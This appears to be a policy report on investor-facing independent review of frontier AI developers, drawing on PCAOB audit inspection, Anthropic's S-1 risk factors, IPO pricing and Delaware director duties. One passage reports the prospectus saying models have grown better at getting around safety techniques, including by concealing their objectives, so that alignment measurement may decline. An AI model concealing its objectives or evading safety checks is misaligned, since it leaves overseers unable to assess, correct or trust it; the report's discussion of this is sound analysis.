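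Several other explanations fit the results less well. Companies that had used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, did not account for most of the increase, which suggests that investors were not mainly reacting to that scandal. The effect was even stronger among companies exempt from a new rule requiring auditors to assess internal financial controls, so that rule is unlikely to explain it.

The study used analysts' forecasts, which are an imperfect measure of what investors expect, and the researchers could not tell whether inspections, new standards or penalties mattered most. The effect was concentrated in profitable companies, because a loss in one year is a poor guide to later earnings. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an economic adviser to it, although the board did not fund the study.

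The researchers did not examine whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Critics complained that inspections led auditors to produce more paperwork without improving their work. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, studied the cost of the separate rule on internal controls by comparing companies just above and below the size at which it first applied. The rule led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but on net it reduced the market value of small companies. This evidence covers one expensive part of the reforms and doesn't show that inspecting auditors was a mistake.

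Fees for AI review could similarly burden small developers more than large ones. If five leading developers equally split the $84 million a year that IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need, each would pay $16.8 million, about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. For a developer that earned $50 million a year, the same fee would be a third of its revenue. The PCAOB avoids this problem by charging listed companies in proportion to their market value. Its fee also doesn't depend on how an inspector judges the work of a company's auditor.

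The PCAOB example supports public inspection of the auditors that AI developers hire, but it is weaker evidence that investors would trust a government test of a model. Accountants use common rules to produce an earnings figure that investors already know how to use, but no equivalent figure exists for AI safety. Investors also saw thousands of earnings announcements from companies with inspected auditors, while the government may review only a few dozen frontier models a year.

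### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an S-1, on October 26, 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the length of the section doesn't measure danger. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, said long lists of risks are common (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

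Some of what Anthropic told investors is much less common. According to NDTV Profit, the company said that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards are adequate. Its models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result".

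That warning also applies to outside reviewers, who usually have less access than the developer. In the illustrative example, suppose models became harder to assess and the skilled reviewer, though just as honest and independent as before, caught only 40% of inadequate developers instead of 80%. The chance that a developer that passed had inadequate controls would then rise from 5% to 14%.

Even if Anthropic did well in a review, its shareholders would still be exposed to other companies' mistakes. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business. Its investors therefore have a reason to want every developer reviewed, including those that would gain by staying out of a voluntary system.

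The prospectus also describes the government as a source of risk. Anthropic said its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, whatever the courts decide. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply-chain risk in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A review by a government in litigation with the company may not reassure investors much, even if the evaluators do excellent work.

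Anthropic also warned that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That is a developer's opinion of insurers' capacity, but there is some evidence that insurers are cautious too. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle such requests quickly and to require explicit AI coverage from developers that sell to governments. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would have a direct reason to read an audit carefully, but only for losses up to its policy limit.

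Financial analysts gave some attention to governance before Anthropic's offering. PitchBook (2026) gave the company a governance score of 8.0 and estimated that the prospectus could move it to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range in its scorecard. PitchBook wanted to know who would control Anthropic and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, would keep its role. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic must balance their interests with its mission. Both comments are about how Anthropic is run, and neither shows how investors would value an outside safety review.

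### What share prices can't yet show

Anthropic was private when the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI was private when it paused training and shelved a release later in the year, so neither had a public share price that could show how investors reacted. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but they earn so much from advertising that the effect of a delayed model would be hard to find in their share prices.

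Anthropic's valuation rose between those events, but this doesn't show that investors welcomed caution. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* values the company at $965 billion after its May funding round. At the offer price in November, it was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, or about $1.5 trillion with employee options and other potential shares. In the meantime, its models improved and its quarterly revenue grew by 47%. Investors might have paid more without the suspension and talk of a slowdown.

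The first day of trading is no more informative. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and its shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price of $83 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). That gain is close to the long-run average for new American listings, which companies tend to price below what the market will pay.

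After Anthropic's IPO, Dario Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its models and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as a narrower commitment to accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but slow down further only if the whole industry does. Investors may have believed either version, or may not have cared. A later delay announced without other news would be a better test of their views, especially if Anthropic's share price could be compared with its rivals'.

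In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public, citing the work needed on safety and alignment (Financial Express, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, 2026). *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) also reported that he would not rush. The company could wait because it had raised $122 billion in March. It had also said in June that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, so safety may not have been its only reason for waiting.

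### What directors owe shareholders

Holland & Knight include directors' duties among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, directors must act loyally and inform themselves before making decisions, but they don't have to maximize revenue every quarter. If they delay a model because they reasonably expect an accident to cost the company more than the delay, a court will rarely question their decision.

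Directors of an ordinary corporation have less freedom to prioritize safety if they can't connect it to the company's long-term value. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled that the directors of Craigslist could not use a takeover defense to protect the site's public-service culture without aiming to benefit its shareholders financially. A board that delayed a model purely for the good of humanity, and recorded that reason in its minutes, would invite a similar challenge.

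Anthropic's directors can give up some profit for safety because the company is a public benefit corporation. But only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the mission, so a member of the public whom a model might harm cannot. Shareholders who sue must own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, which is about 20,600 shares at Anthropic's first closing price. OpenAI's recapitalization put its directors under a stricter rule, which allows them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

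Shareholders who dislike a delay would also struggle to replace Anthropic's board. According to the Tech Portal, the company's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. thezvi notes that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Investors' best protection against a reckless founder may therefore be information that helps them decide whether to sell their shares.

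Independent review could help directors justify delaying a launch if the audit is critical, or going ahead if it is favorable. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. This protection gives a board a reason to look for an agreeable auditor, although a court could ask how carefully the company chose the auditor. The protection does not clearly extend to a government tester, which the company doesn't choose, but the tester's report would still help show that directors had informed themselves.

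No report could protect directors who knowingly broke the law. Directors may not approve an illegal pacing agreement, even if they believe it is good for the company and its mission.

### False assurance

Investors could easily read too much into an official pass. A model that passed a cybersecurity test may still pose biological risks, and the result may no longer hold once the developer changes the model. The developer and its investors may also check less carefully because they assume the government has already checked.

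A failed review can leave investors worse off than no review, as it did for some of Bernard Madoff's investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined his business several times without discovering that it was a Ponzi scheme. The commission's inspector general reported in 2009 that Madoff had mentioned those examinations to reassure hesitant investors.

The SEC requires every American prospectus to carry a notice that the commission has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. The government could require a similar notice whenever a developer mentions an official test, along with the model version, the dangers covered and the date. Officials would also have to avoid implying approval, unlike the Commerce secretary who described his department's work as approving Fable 5.

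A careful disclaimer may not stop investors from expecting the government to rescue a company it has reviewed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that finance American mortgages, told investors that the government did not guarantee their debt, but many lenders assumed it would help anyway. Passmore (2005), in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity*, estimated that this belief lowered the companies' borrowing rates by about 0.4 percentage points. The government took control of both companies in 2008 and eventually put in about $190 billion.

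Supervision was only one reason for that belief. Congress had also created both companies, and much of the housing market depended on them. Congress didn't create the AI developers, but they have become important to the government as suppliers and to other companies as customers. So far, lenders don't seem to treat Anthropic as a safe borrower. thezvi reports that its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt yields about 8.5%.

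He also points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Investors can't profit from predicting that outcome, and in any smaller disaster they can lose no more than they invested. Share prices could therefore remain high even if a review missed a serious danger to the public.

A government investment would strengthen the expectation of a rescue. Mint reported in June that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration, on terms that neither had disclosed. If the government owned part of a developer, it could lose money by delaying the developer's model. Keeping the officials who manage the investment out of the review would reduce that conflict of interest, but lenders might still doubt that the government would let a company it partly owned fail.
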